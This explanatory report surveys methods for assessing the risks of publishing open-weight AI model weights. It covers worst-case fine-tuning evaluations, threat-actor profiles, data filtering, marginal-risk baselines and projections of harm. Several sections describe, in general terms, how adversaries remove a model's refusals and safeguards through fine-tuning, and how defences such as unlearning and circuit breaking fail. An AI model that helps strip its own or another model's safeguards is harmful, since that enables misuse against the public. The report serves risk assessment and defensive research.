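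Wallace and colleagues also compared gpt-oss with three other open-weight models, DeepSeek's R1-0528, Kimi K2 and Qwen3 Thinking, but lacked the capacity to fine-tune them in the same way. The comparison therefore underestimates what an adversary could already do with those models and makes gpt-oss look riskier relative to them. They concluded that releasing gpt-oss might slightly increase the biological capability available from open-weight models, without significantly advancing the frontier. This finding contributed to OpenAI's decision to publish the weights, although the study did not try to determine the overall level of risk.

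### How many releases had such tests

Casper and colleagues looked for tampering evaluations in the documentation of ten popular families of language models released in 2025, including Qwen3, DeepSeek-R1, Gemma 3 and GLM-4.5. Only OpenAI's gpt-oss had one. They found none for the image and video generators most associated with deepfakes, including Stable Diffusion and Flux. A developer may have run tests without reporting them. The survey ends in October 2025, so it doesn't cover any evaluations other developers have reported since.

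Part of the test would have been cheap for an image generator. People use about 20 pictures of a particular person to make an add-on that depicts them, so a developer could have used a consenting volunteer's photographs to check whether its model allowed this. A test like OpenAI's needs far more expertise and computing power, and a small developer may not be able to afford it.

Researchers increasingly regard these tests as a requirement. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) treats analysis under malicious fine-tuning as part of any worst-case assessment of open weights. Tse and colleagues call this analysis a necessary step before release and want auditors to have full access to the weights, since an auditor who can only send requests to a model can't test changes to it. They want assessors to test other changes too, such as merging, compression and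 direct edits to the weights. OpenAI's study concentrated on reinforcement learning, with brief trials of other training and different ways to run the model.

### Describing the adversary

A worst-case result is hard to interpret unless the assessor says who the adversary is. *Toward a Threat Actor Profiling Taxonomy for Pre-Release Risk Management*, a master's project at Tsinghua University, proposes six attributes: skill with AI, knowledge of the harmful field, organisation, infrastructure, money and time. Each has four or five levels. Money, for example, ranges from under $1,000 to over $10 million, and time from under a day to more than six months.

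The table sets the project's two worked examples beside the adversary in the gpt-oss study.

| Attribute | Radicalised researcher | Criminal hacking group | OpenAI's adversary |
|---|---|---|---|
| Skill with AI | Little beyond consumer chatbots | Can build tools around a model | Can retrain a model |
| Knowledge of the field | Graduate training in microbiology | Limited knowledge of its targets | Can collect specialist data |
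| Organisation | Works alone | Five people, informal leadership | Not stated |
| Infrastructure | Shared university laboratory | Rented | Strong training infrastructure |
| Money | Under $1,000 | $50,000 to $1 million | $1 million to $10 million for computing |
| Time | One to six months | One day to one week | Not stated |

These differences affect what an assessor should test. The researcher already knows the biology, so testing the model on facts would reveal little. The taxonomy suggests testing whether the model helps with planning instead. The criminals need information about their targets, so it would be more useful to test how quickly the model supplies it.

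The attributes also affect how many attempts a test should allow. Wallace and colleagues estimated that gpt-oss would need 367 tries at each of the professional hacking exercises to solve 75% of them. An attacker working on their own machine could make that many attempts to find flaws in published code, but hundreds of failures on a live system would probably alert the defenders.

Companies seldom describe adversaries this precisely. The taxonomy compares the safety policies of 12 developers as of April 2026. Magic, a start-up, described a malicious actor who has the ability of a talented computer science student and can use three months and $1 million of computing. Several others used terms such as "well-resourced" without giving an amount, and Cohere, NAVER and Nvidia described no adversary at all. Major developers of open-weight models, such as DeepSeek and MiniMax, have largely not published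 such descriptions.

The taxonomy needs more testing. It assigns the radicalised researcher a level of AI skill defined as running one's own models, although the researcher's description mentions only basic consumer interfaces. It also classes the criminals' rented infrastructure as self-controlled. Two assessors could easily place the same adversary at different levels.

A single profile can also mislead for an open-weight model, because one person may modify the model and another misuse it. The researcher in the table couldn't retrain gpt-oss, but could download a version that someone else had retrained and published. An assessor therefore has to combine the skill and budget of the most capable person likely to share a modified model with the intentions of the most dangerous person likely to download it.

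### What a fixed budget covers

As computing gets cheaper and training methods improve, a test done on a given dollar budget covers less of what adversaries could do with the same money. Suppose making a released model dangerous takes $4 million of training, and an assessor who tests with $1 million finds nothing alarming. If the cost of that training halves every year, an adversary with $1 million can afford it after two years, and it falls below $50,000 after a little over six.

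The drop to $50,000 would matter because few violent groups have had millions to spend. The taxonomy cites a study of 40 terrorist plots in Western Europe between 1994 and 2013, nearly all of which cost less than $50,000 in today's money. The September 11 attacks cost roughly $900,000. One exception was the Japanese cult Aum Shinrikyo, which spent about $69 million on its sarin programme. A seven-figure test budget therefore exceeds what most past terrorists spent on an attack, but not what the best-funded group spent.

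An assessor can try to allow for falling costs by testing with more money than the adversary has now. If costs halve every *h* years, a budget buys 2^(*t*/*h*) times as much training after *t* years. To cover the next five years, a $1 million test would have to grow to $32 million if costs halved every year, or to about $5.7 million if they halved every two years. These rates are illustrative, and the real rate will differ between training, running the model and collecting data.

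A cheaper approach is to test at several smaller budgets and see whether the score is still rising. In the gpt-oss study, having many copies of the model vote on the answer did not improve its biology scores, so cheaper computing is unlikely to make that method dangerous. Success in the hacking exercises did keep rising with the number of attempts, so a fall in the cost per attempt would matter for hacking. The taxonomy also cites work by the UK AI Security Institute, a government body, which found that success rates on cyber tasks rise with the amount of text a model may generate, so earlier tests with tight limits had underestimated what attackers could do.

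### How long safeguards in the weights last

If the safeguards in a model's weights survived tampering, its developer could rely less on the model being weak. Researchers usually measure a safeguard's durability by how much further training it takes to restore a harmful ability. In each training step, the model processes a batch of examples and its weights change once.

Casper and colleagues report that papers proposing a defence often claim it withstands training on thousands or tens of thousands of examples. They also report that when other researchers attack these defences, even the best last only several hundred training steps, and many fail within dozens. Some of the difference arises because one step can use many examples. At 16 examples a step, for instance, 300 steps would use 4,800 examples.

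Other research has found defences easier to undo. Unlearning, for example, tries to remove knowledge from a model after training. In a November 2025 update, Bengio and colleagues cited research showing that fine-tuning on fewer than 100 examples could reverse it, which is about six steps at 16 examples a step.

Much of the dispute is about which attacks to test. A defence may hold at one training speed and fail at another, or resist fine-tuning but fail when someone compresses the model. Suppose a defence fails against 5% of the possible settings. A tester who tries ten settings at random has a 60% chance (0.95¹⁰) of finding none that work, while an attacker can keep trying. Some defences have withstood repeated fine-tuning, but they usually damage the model's general knowledge and fluency so much that few people would want to use it.

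Even a safeguard that withstands thousands of training steps may add little to an attacker's costs. Casper and colleagues estimate that such an attack might take only minutes and cost tens of dollars. Once one person removes a safeguard and publishes the result, everyone can use it, so the safeguard's durability depends on the most determined person who tries to remove it.

### Filtering the training data

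Keeping dangerous knowledge out of a model is the most promising way to make a safeguard last. O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025) tested this in *Deep Ignorance* by training language models with 6.9 billion weights from scratch, some on ordinary data and others on data without text related to biological threats.

The filter worked in two stages. A keyword search passed about 91% of the documents as safe, and a small language model checked the rest. Filtering took less than 1% of the computing needed for training. The strictest version skipped the second stage and removed every document the keyword search flagged, including a lot of harmless biology.

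The researchers could not ask a model to build a weapon, so they tested related but fairly harmless knowledge with a public set of multiple-choice questions. The set was a poor measure, because always choosing the longest answer scored 46%, compared with 25% for random guessing. They therefore removed questions that other models could answer from the options alone. They also made a harder version that did not show the model the options side by side. On that version, the filtered models did no better than chance. The researchers saw no loss of ability in unrelated subjects.

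The researchers then tried to teach the models the missing knowledge with up to 10,000 steps of fine-tuning on about 300 million tokens of relevant scientific text. The filtered models resisted this more than ten times better than models with defences added after training. They also kept their protection after fine-tuning on ordinary Wikipedia text. Circuit breaking, an alternative defence that disrupts a model's internal processing of a topic, quickly stopped working under the same harmless training. Filtering may therefore be especially useful for preventing derivatives from losing their safeguards by accident.

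O'Brien and colleagues ask whether 10,000 steps is enough, and concede that it isn't very much in absolute terms. Each attack took about 17 hours on two Nvidia chips, which comes to roughly $100 at an assumed rental price of $3 per chip-hour. They think good training data may be a bigger obstacle than computing. The question set and its accompanying texts cost their organisers more than $200,000, and truly dangerous material would be harder to assemble. But this obstacle can disappear after release, because a dataset is as easy to copy as a model.

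The filtered models also had a more immediate weakness, which was that they could use facts they had never learned if the prompt included them. The researchers wrote 1,000 questions from the summaries of biology papers, and the models answered well when given the relevant summary with each question. A user can therefore supply what the filter took out by connecting such a model to a search engine or a collection of papers. Circuit breaking prevented the models from using the summaries, but none of the defences, alone or combined, withstood fine-tuning and supplied information together.

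How much this weakness matters depends on the user. O'Brien and colleagues note that a person who can find the right paper could simply read it, so the model may add little. Casper and colleagues point out that human experts are better than beginners at searching for specialist information, and suggest that the same could be true of models. If so, a filtered model might be much less useful for a complex task, even with a search engine. They knew of no direct test of this in large models.

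OpenAI's gpt-oss matched o4-mini in biology despite its filtered training data, which seems to contradict *Deep Ignorance*, but the two teams treated their data differently. OpenAI filtered for hazardous material and roughly halved the text from several biology datasets, while O'Brien and colleagues removed every document their filter caught. Models may learn a subject almost as well from half the text. Casper and colleagues also suspect that the details of the filter matter, but developers publish too little about their filters for a precise comparison.

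Wallace and colleagues draw the more reassuring conclusion from the same result that if removing biology data barely reduced the model's knowledge, putting it back might not help an adversary much. They did not test this, and they list as a limitation the possibility that further training on the documents that were filtered out would make the model more capable.

Filtering seems to work for removing specialised scientific knowledge, which comes from a small share of documents, but it works less well against offensive text or a willingness to help with harmful requests, because neither requires precise knowledge. In cybersecurity, attackers and defenders need many of the same skills, so a filter that removed the harmful ones could also make the model worse at legitimate programming. All the evidence from *Deep Ignorance* comes from small models that performed well below the best models of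 their size, so larger models might need stricter filters.

### What a worst-case test can bound

A tampering evaluation covers only the techniques the assessor tried and the budget they spent, so, like any other capability test, it gives a lower bound on what the model can be made to do. O'Brien and colleagues acknowledge this limit in their own attacks. The computer scientist David Krueger, whom the threat-actor taxonomy quotes, told Canada's House of Commons in February 2026 that existing tests can show that a system is dangerous but not that it is safe.

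To decide on a release, the assessor needs to leave a margin. Let S be the modified model's score and D the score at which it would become dangerous. The model stays below the danger level for as long as

S + u + g(t) < D,

where u is the extra ability that existing techniques could have produced if the assessor had tried them, and g(t) is the gain from techniques and tools that people develop in the *t* years after the test. A thorough test measures S and makes u small, but it leaves g(t) unknown.

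Leaving out g(t) may not matter for several years if a model is far below the danger level, but even a small gain can take a model that is already close past it. Assessors don't know D precisely, because no test score corresponds exactly to a level such as OpenAI's "High". Comparing gpt-oss with o3 avoids the need for an exact score, but it can't show how far o3 was below the danger level.

The cybersecurity results show that estimates of future gains can be misleading. Wallace and colleagues were not surprised that specialised training barely improved gpt-oss, because the model had already had extensive general training. GLM-5.2 had also had extensive training, yet within eight weeks Z.ai more than doubled its score on one test of exploiting software flaws. Z.ai had a larger model than OpenAI did, and a much broader set of tasks than OpenAI's 264 exercises. OpenAI's result is therefore weak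 evidence about what better training material could do later, although it is good evidence about the material OpenAI had in 2025.

An assessor can test a model with the best tools available at the time, but not with tools that come later. OpenAI gave the modified gpt-oss a basic web browser and a command line, although the researchers knew that others had got better results from systems that split a task among several agents.

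Wallace and colleagues expected that even small open models might reach "High" if progress continued at a similar pace. A worst-case test would then count against release unless the developer had safeguards that survived modification of the model. Tse and colleagues report that current safeguards typically fail across the range of changes an adversary could make.

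## Comparing a release with what is already available, now and later

A worst-case test estimates what an attacker could do with a model. To find the marginal risk of releasing the model, an assessor must also estimate what the attacker could do without it.

### A six-step method

*On the Societal Impact of Open Foundation Models* (Kapoor, Bommasani and colleagues, 2024) sets out six steps for estimating marginal risk. One of its examples is an attacker who uses a language model to search software for flaws automatically.

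| Step | What the assessor works out | Answer for software flaws in early 2024 |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Threat | Who would misuse the model, how, and with what resources | Anyone from a lone hacker to a government |
| 2. Existing risk | What these people can do without open models | Attackers already have automated search tools and need only one flaw |
| 3. Existing defences | What already limits the harm | Layers of security, rewards for reporting flaws, and defenders' use of the same search tools |
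| 4. Marginal risk | What open models add | No known case of malicious users succeeding this way |
| 5. New defences | How easily defenders could respond | They can use language models to improve their own tools |
| 6. Assumptions | What the conclusion depends on | Defenders keep better access to good tools and invest in using them, and models don't greatly favour attackers |

Kapoor and colleagues concluded that open models added little risk in this case. Using the same steps, they reached the opposite conclusion about sexual images of real people. People had long made such images with Photoshop, and a bot on the chat service Telegram had generated more than 100,000. But once someone had fine-tuned an open image generator to depict a particular woman, people with no editing skills could make such images of her. New defences also looked weak because the generators ran on ordinary laptops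 and phones.

The conclusion about software flaws needed revising within three years. *Open-weight models*, a page listing work by the research organisation Epoch AI, includes an October 2026 result in which GLM-5.3 turned security fixes for the Firefox browser into working attacks on six releases, at roughly $1,000 each. The fixes were already public, but users had not yet received them. The result shows that criminals could do this, but it came from a research exercise and is not evidence that they have. An assessor would also need to know what the same attacks would cost with a closed model or a human expert, but could not now reuse the 2024 answer to step 4 without checking it again.

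Kapoor and colleagues applied their steps to seven earlier studies of misuse and found six incomplete. Those six could be right about the dangers they described, but they did not show that open models had increased those dangers. The method can't weigh the risk of a release against its benefits, and it covers only dangers that someone has already thought of.

### Which baseline

Suppose an attacker has a 1% chance of completing some attack without modern AI, 4% with the best model already available and 4.5% with a new model. Against a "pre-AI" baseline, the new model's marginal risk is 3.5 percentage points, which is the risk added by AI as a whole. Against a "post-AI" baseline, which includes existing models, it is 0.5 percentage points, which is the risk this release would add.

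These terms come from *Distinguishing Pre-AI and Post-AI Baselines in Marginal Risk Reporting*, a 2025 conference paper that found developers' safety policies inconsistent about which baseline they referred to. The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body whose members include Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI, described the differences in a June 2025 report. Anthropic used a fixed 2023 baseline when it first assessed a model's risk, before considering safeguards. Meta asked whether a model enabled outcomes that people could not achieve with existing tools, including other advanced models. In the example above, the figure would be close to 3.5 points with Anthropic's baseline and half a point with Meta's.

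A developer deciding whether to publish a model's weights can also compare that release with offering the same model only through an API. This comparison isolates the effect of opening the weights. Kapoor and colleagues warn that it requires an accurate assessment of how well the API's safeguards work. If people can easily get around them, opening the weights adds less risk than it seems to.

Some companies also use their competitors as a baseline for safeguards. *Assessing Risk Relative to Competitors* (Williams, Dreksler and colleagues, 2025) found 13 organisations with published safety policies in October 2025. At least six of the policies referred, explicitly or implicitly, to marginal risk relative to competitors' models. Under such a policy, a company might weaken its safeguards because a rival had released an equally capable model with weaker ones. Williams and colleagues doubt that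 companies can make this comparison reliably, since they often lack good information about a rival's model and its safeguards.

Open weights remove part of this difficulty. A developer can download a rival's open model, test it, and assume that a determined attacker will remove its refusals. A fair comparison still takes a lot of work, and the one OpenAI did for gpt-oss was incomplete.

Even when two models are equally dangerous, the second can add risk. According to Williams and colleagues, misuse would stay the same only if attackers know about the first model, can switch to it easily, and gain nothing from using both. The first two conditions often fail for casual misusers, who tend to use whatever is easiest to find and run. A famous company's release could reach many people who would never have come across an obscure model with the same abilities. Accidents also increase with the number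 of users. If two models give dangerous medical advice, the second harms people who would not have used the first.

### How small increases compound

Suppose ten releases each raise the total risk by 5% of its previous level. After the second release, the total is 1.05², or about 1.10 times the original. After the tenth, it is 1.05¹⁰, or about 1.63 times the original, an increase of 63% even though no single release raised it by more than 5%. If five developers each made two such releases a year, the total would reach this level in one year and would be more than 11 times the original after five.

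A limit on the risk each release adds therefore doesn't limit the total increase. To keep the increase from 50 releases below 25%, each release would have to add less than about 0.45%, and no assessor can measure risk that precisely. A developer can also stay under a limit by publishing several slightly better models instead of one that is much better.

The *International AI Safety Report 2026* warns that successive releases can together increase risk substantially even if each one looks acceptable. The Frontier Model Forum calls this "risk creep" and adds that an irresponsible release can shift the baseline for everyone. Its acknowledgment of the problem is more convincing because its members would benefit from a lenient baseline.

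The risk from actual releases may not compound as steadily as in the example. An attacker who always uses the best available model gains little from a release that is no better. Defences also improve, and if they cut the risk by 3% after each release, ten releases would raise the total by about 20% instead of 63%.

Open weights make increases in risk harder to reverse, because an open model stays in the baseline for every later assessment. The conference paper on baselines recommends that developers prepare to reduce the overall risk by the time it becomes unacceptable. For models already published, that reduction would have to come from better defences, such as faster software repairs or screening of DNA orders.

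A fixed baseline shows the accumulated increase, but the Frontier Model Forum sees two problems with it. A developer that held to a 2023 standard could fall behind less careful competitors. The world also changes for reasons unrelated to AI, so a fixed baseline becomes less realistic each year. These are stronger objections to using a fixed baseline alone than to reporting it alongside a current one. An assessor could report both the half point this release adds and the 3.5 points AI has added since 2023, with little extra work.

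### When an equivalent model would have appeared anyway

While compounding makes a series of releases riskier than each one looks, replacement can make a single release less harmful than it looks.

If an open model enables ten successful attacks a month, attackers will carry out 600 attacks with it over five years. But if another developer would have published an equally useful model six months later, the release is responsible only for the 60 attacks in the first six months, because attackers would have used the other model for the rest. An assessment that covered only those six months would miss almost none of the harm attributable to the release, even though people kept using the model for years.

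This depends heavily on how sure the assessor is that a replacement would appear. If there is a 20% chance that none would have appeared within the five years, the expected number of attacks attributable to the release is 0.8 × 60 + 0.2 × 600, or 168. More than two-thirds of these come from the case in which no replacement appears.

When a comparable model comes out six months after a release, it doesn't undo the harm done in the meantime. Abusive images made in those six months may circulate for decades. Defenders also have six months less to prepare for the new ability.

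### How far open models trail closed ones

Several organisations estimate how many months the best open models lag behind the best closed ones. In May 2026, Epoch AI put the average lag since January at four months. It used the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI), which combines results from many tests into one score.

For each day of the period, Epoch AI took the best open model available and looked for the most recent date on which the leading model of any kind was not clearly better. It repeatedly resampled the test results, recalculated the scores, and counted the open model as having caught up if it came out ahead in at least 5% of the samples. This is a generous standard. When Epoch AI required the open model's score to be strictly higher, the lag grew to six months.

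In July 2026, the UK AI Security Institute published the results of its own cybersecurity tests in *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* On 70 short tasks, the open-weight model GLM-5.2 performed about as well as Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6, a closed model released four months earlier. It did less well on longer attacks. In a 32-step attack on a simulated company network, which would take an expert about 20 hours, it got only as far as Opus 4.5, which was almost seven months older than GLM-5.2. The network had no active defenders, so none of the models faced realistic opposition.

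| Estimate | Abilities covered | Lag |
|---|---|---|
| Epoch AI, October 2025 | General | About 3 months |
| Epoch AI, May 2026 | General | 4 months, or 6 by the stricter standard |
| AISI, July 2026 | Cybersecurity | 4 to 7 months |
| Epoch AI, September 2026 | Visual reasoning about furniture assembly | About 7 months |
| Epoch AI, October 2026 | Cybersecurity | 6 to 7 months |

The estimates differ too much in method to show a trend. AISI found that the cybersecurity lag had narrowed from between 6 and 10 months in 2025, while Epoch AI's general estimate grew slightly between October 2025 and May 2026.

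The true lag may be longer. Epoch AI points out that open models tend to do worse on private tests, perhaps because their developers train more heavily for the public ones. Closed developers also don't always release their best models, and Epoch AI can't score a model without enough public results. CAISI, a US government body that tests AI models, judged GLM-5.2 probably the most capable open model for cybersecurity at its release, but significantly weaker than the strongest closed American models. The lag may also be shorter, since AISI made no special effort to get the best performance out of the open models, and Interconnects notes that standard comparisons run models with simple tools instead of the coding software that developers train them to use.

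A model's price matters to an attacker, as well as its ability. AISI estimated that a long attempt on one of its simulated networks cost about $85 with Opus 4.5 or 4.6, $46 with GLM-5.2 and $1.19 with DeepSeek's V4-Pro, though V4-Pro made less progress. An open model can therefore add risk without matching the best closed model, if it makes an existing ability much cheaper.

### Why the lag is not the replacement time

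The estimates of four and seven months measure how long ago closed models reached the level of today's best open model. They don't predict when open models will reach the level of today's best closed model, so it would be a mistake to use either figure in the calculation of replacement as the time until an equivalent open model appears.

Suppose a closed model scores 100 in February and an open model matches it in June, so the measured lag is four months. In April, a new closed model scores 140. If open models improve by five points a month from June, they won't reach 140 until the following February, ten months after the closed model did. AISI makes the same point about its own results. Two closed models, Anthropic's Mythos Preview and OpenAI's GPT-5.5, made unusually large gains in April 2026, and AISI says its estimate can't predict whether open models will repeat them.

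A developer deciding whether to publish weights also needs to know how soon another open model would provide the same abilities if it held back, which the lag between closed and open models doesn't measure. For an attacker, a closed model that reached the same level months ago is a poor substitute, because its developer can monitor and ban users. An open replacement could take much longer than the lag to appear if one developer is far ahead of all other open developers, but if several are close together, it could take weeks or already exist.

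Some open-weight models are matched by another open model within weeks of release, or even before it, according to Epoch AI's scores. DeepSeek released V3.2, which scores 146.5, on 1 December 2025, and Moonshot released the open-weight Kimi K2.5, which scores 148.2, eight weeks later. Alibaba released an open Qwen model with a score of 145.8 eleven days before OpenAI released gpt-oss-120b, which scores 140.8. These scores are uncertain by several points in either direction. They also measure general ability, and a model with many equals on that measure may have none in biology or hacking. An assessor would therefore have to compare open models on the particular danger in question.

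### The dispute over marginal risk

In January 2025, Bengio and colleagues reported a "high-level consensus" that assessors should judge the risks of openness by marginal risk, meaning how much a release changes risk compared with what is already available. The argument is that a developer controls only its own decision. If people could get an equivalent model the same day, withholding this one would prevent almost no harm and would deprive researchers, hospitals and small companies of its benefits. Counting all the harm people could do with the model would overstate how much harm withholding it would prevent, because the count would include attacks that would happen anyway.

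Critics object that comparing a release with what is already available lets each developer use the others as an excuse. Williams and colleagues compare this to a worker who spends his career at five asbestos mines, where exposure at any two would have been enough to make him ill. Each company could argue that he would have become ill without the exposure at its mine, but some courts would still hold all five liable. Similarly, a regulator would not let an airline relax its safety measures because a competitor had killed more passengers.

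Suppose two developers, A and B, have equally dangerous models, and 100 attacks in total will follow if one or both publish. A expects B to publish, so it calculates that its own release adds no attacks. B reasons the same way about A. Both publish, and 100 attacks follow that neither developer counted in its assessment and that would not have happened if both had held back.

A's calculation is correct only if B would publish regardless of what A does. If there is a 30% chance that B would hold back when A does, A's release is responsible for an expected 30 attacks. An assessment of marginal risk can therefore cover this case if it includes how one developer's decision affects the others. But nobody can measure that probability reliably, and A has a commercial reason to assume it is zero.

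Developers' own policies are evidence that one company's release can directly change what another considers acceptable. Williams and colleagues quote OpenAI's policy, which allowed the company to relax its safeguards if a rival released a comparably dangerous model without similar protection. OpenAI would first have to confirm that this did not meaningfully increase the overall risk, announce the change and keep its safeguards stronger than the rival's. That last condition offers less protection when a model's weights are open, because users can remove many of the safeguards.

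If A holds back, B may instead publish sooner because it sees a chance to win A's customers. A's restraint would then prevent less harm than A expected, perhaps none.

Releases also influence one another technically, because developers can train new models on an open model's outputs. Suppose that, in the earlier example, the equivalent model that appears after six months exists only because its developer trained it on the first model's outputs. The first release would then be responsible for all 600 attacks instead of 60, though the second developer would share some of the responsibility. An assessor who assumes every similar later model would have appeared anyway will miss this harm, and the underestimate will be largest for the most influential releases.

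Waiting can reduce this uncertainty. Tse and colleagues point out that a developer can open a closed model later but can't reverse an open release. A developer could therefore offer its model through an API and publish the weights once another open model had the same dangerous abilities. If such a model appeared within eight weeks, researchers and businesses would have lost fairly little from the delay. If none appeared for a year, the developer would have learned that releasing early would have made a large difference.

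If developers wait to release a model until an equivalent is available, the least careful developer decides when everyone else publishes. A limit on total risk, measured from a fixed baseline, would stop a developer from following. Defenders of the marginal-risk approach could fairly reply that holding back prevents little harm once others have released equivalent models. It would matter mainly if it made competitors more willing to hold back the next, more capable model.

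## Projecting harm over the years after release

Comparing a release with the alternatives shows how much harm it adds at a given moment. To estimate the harm over a model's lifetime, an assessor also has to project how many people will use it in later years, what they will do with it and how well defences will work by then.

### The projection formula

The harm attributable to a release is the harm that follows it minus the harm that would have happened without it:

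H = Σ Uₜ mₜ Sₜ (1 − dₜ) − Σ U′ₜ m′ₜ S′ₜ (1 − d′ₜ)

The sums run over every month or year *t* after release. In each period, U is the number of people who use the model, a derivative or a substitute, and m is the chance that any given user misuses it. S is the average harm from a misuse that nothing stops, and d is the share of misuse that defences stop. The terms with primes are the values these quantities would have in the same period if the developer had kept the weights private.

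Suppose 100,000 people use a model in one month, and one in 10,000 tries to defraud someone with it. A successful fraud costs its victim $50,000 on average, but banks and spam filters stop 80% of attempts. The harm that month is 100,000 × 0.0001 × $50,000 × 0.2, or $100,000. If the same people would have done $60,000 of harm with other tools, the release accounts for the remaining $40,000.

This formula combines existing methods and is not an established standard. Its core comes from *Harmonizing AI Safety Thresholds* (Anterola, Ball and colleagues, 2026), which multiplies the number of attacks in a year by the chance of success and the harm per success, then subtracts the harm that would occur without AI. The formula above extends this calculation over many years because the developer of an open-weight model can't stop the harm by withdrawing the model.

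An assessor should do the calculation separately for each kind of harm. An average severity across a thousand people making fake sexual images and one group planning a biological attack would describe neither. The severity also has to include later harm from each output, such as the harm done when people keep sharing an image for years.

### How much of the harm comes in the first year

The numbers in this example are invented. Suppose that people carry out successful attacks with a model at a rate of 100 a year on the day of its release, and that use of the model halves every 18 months. After a year, use has fallen to 63% of its starting level (2^(−12/18)). Attacks therefore fall by 37% a year, and the first year accounts for 37% of all the attacks ever carried out with the model.

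Now suppose better tools also let each user carry out 30% more attacks every year. The number of attacks then changes by a factor of 0.63 × 1.3, or 0.82, each year. It falls by only 18% a year, so the first year accounts for 18% of the total.

In the last two rows of the table, the growth is the same, but an equivalent model becomes available after six months, which ends the harm attributable to the release.

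| Assumptions | Attributable attacks | Share in first three months | Share in first year |
|---|---|---|---|
| Use halves every 18 months | 216 | 11% | 37% |
| Attacks per user also grow 30% a year | 501 | 5% | 18% |
| Growth, with an equivalent model certain after six months | 48 | 51% | 100% |
| Growth, with a 20% chance that no equivalent would ever have appeared | 138 | 18% | 41% |

Growth in attacks per user raises the first year's attacks only from 80 to 91, but it more than doubles the total. An assessor who counted attacks for a year after release would have trouble telling the two cases apart. If attacks per user grew by more than 59% a year, that growth would outpace the decline in use, and annual attacks would rise until defences improved or people abandoned the model.

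Even with an 80% chance of a replacement after six months, 59% of the expected attacks come after the first year. If an assessment stops at the deployment window, how much it misses therefore depends at least as much on confidence that a replacement will appear as on how long people use the model.

### Estimating how many people use a model

Downloads are a natural starting point for projecting harm, but Hugging Face doesn't publish a model's download history. Bhandari, Chen and Gao (2025) therefore recorded the totals themselves every day from September 2024 for *Forecasting Open-Weight AI Model Growth on HuggingFace*.

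Even a complete download history would not give the number of users. Automated downloads inflate the count, while a company may download a model once for thousands of employees. People can run a saved model offline for years without leaving a public record, so the number of users can grow while downloads fall. If a model gains 1,000 users in its first month and 500 in its second, and 90% of the first group keep using it, the total rises from 1,000 to 1,400 even though downloads halve.

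Model use is better documented in science, because researchers usually name the models they work with. Trišović (2026), in *The Shrinking Lifespan of LLMs in Science*, tracked 62 language models across 108,514 papers that cited them. An AI classifier identified 22,504 papers that had used a model as a research tool rather than only mentioning one. Use of a model typically rose and then declined. It peaked four years after release for models from 2019, but only 18 months after release for models from 2023.

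Trišović defines a model's lifespan as the time its use stays above half of its peak. Each successive year's models had 23% shorter lifespans and took 27% less time to reach peak use. A model's release year predicted its lifespan much better than its size, its design or whether its weights were open.

Because use rises before it peaks, the first months can be even less representative than they would be if use decayed steadily from release. If use followed a parabola that started at zero, peaked at 18 months and returned to zero after three years, the first year would account for 26% of all use and the first three months for 2%.

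These results may not carry over to misuse. Scientists have good reasons to move to the newest model, but someone who makes fake images may be happy with an old one that works. Stable Diffusion 1.5 and MythoMax, for example, stayed in use for years after newer models came out. Papers also take months to write and publish, so the peak in citations probably comes later than the peak in use.

Trišović left out models whose use was still rising, because nobody could yet know when they would peak. Leaving them out can make recent models look shorter-lived than they are. The trend remained when Trišović included only models with longer records, so the omission probably doesn't explain all of it.

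Survival analysis, which medical researchers use to study how long patients live, can include cases that are still ongoing when the data end. Suppose an assessor follows 100 models and counts each as lasting until its use falls below half its peak. In the first year, 30 fall below that level. Another 20 are so new that their data end after that year. Of the remaining 50, 15 fall below it in the second year. The estimated chance that a model lasts two years is 0.7 × 0.7, or 49%. Leaving out the 20 new models would give 35 out of 80, or 44%. But this method assumes that the new models will last as long as the older ones, and Trišović's results suggest they won't.

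Popularity rankings also suggest that models are used for only a short time. According to *What do we know about Hugging Face?* (2024), about half of the 1,000 most popular models on Hugging Face were replaced from one snapshot to the next, while the most popular packages on NPM, a registry of ordinary software, stayed stable. But a model can drop out of the top 1,000 and still keep most of its users.

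To forecast growth, Bhandari and colleagues adapted a formula for citations of scientific papers. It gives the number of fine-tuned derivatives *t* months after release as

c(t) = e^(λΦ((ln t − μ)/σ)) − 1,

where Φ is a curve that rises from 0 to 1. The value of μ determines how soon growth comes, σ how long it continues, and λ how large the total becomes. Over a very long time, the number of derivatives approaches e^λ − 1.

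The formula fit past growth well for most models but failed for ten of the 50 with the most derivatives. All ten were less than a year old at the time, and assessors most need forecasts for new models. A good fit to past growth also doesn't guarantee a sensible long-term total. With the published λ of 17.2 for one version of Llama 2, the formula eventually gives about 30 million derivatives, but Laufer and colleagues found only 1.86 million models of any kind on Hugging Face.

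Bhandari and colleagues also used 20 days of data to forecast that DeepSeek's R1 would reach 1.3 billion downloads within 75 days of release. This forecast was probably far too high. It implies an average of 17 million downloads a day, whereas gpt-oss-120b, another very popular model, had a little over 3 million a month. The researchers note that the formula fits download counts less well than counts of derivative models, partly because their records for many models start long after release.

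### Estimating harm per user

Crime statistics rarely show which AI model a criminal used, if any. Assessors therefore break an attack into steps and estimate how much a model helps with each.

Suppose an attack has five steps, each with a 50% chance of success if the earlier ones have worked. The chance of completing all five is 0.5⁵, or 3.1%. If AI raises every step to 60%, the chance becomes 7.8%, about two and a half times as high. If it raises only two steps to 60%, the chance is 4.5%.

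Anterola and colleagues describe a similar chain of steps for biological attacks. Chatbots help mainly with steps that depend on information, such as choosing an agent and planning, while obtaining materials and preparing them for use depend more on physical access and practical skill. They concluded that there was too little evidence to estimate the harm from such attacks. Multiplying guesses for each step would have produced a number that looked precise but still lacked enough evidence to support it.

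In *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse*, Barrett, Murray and colleagues (2025) model the steps of a cyberattack as a Bayesian network, a diagram in which the probability of each event depends on others. They first estimate the risk without AI, then use models' scores on hacking tests to estimate how AI changes it. By repeatedly drawing random values for the uncertain quantities, they get a range of possible harm instead of a single figure.

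Some of the estimates in this network come from language models. According to Anterola and colleagues, human experts estimated AI's effect for only one of nine scenarios, a ransomware attack on a small business. They used the Delphi method, in which experts give estimates, see what the others said and then revise their own. Comparing their estimates with a language model's can show whether the two agree, but both may be wrong. The experts may also have read the same papers and share the same mistaken assumptions.

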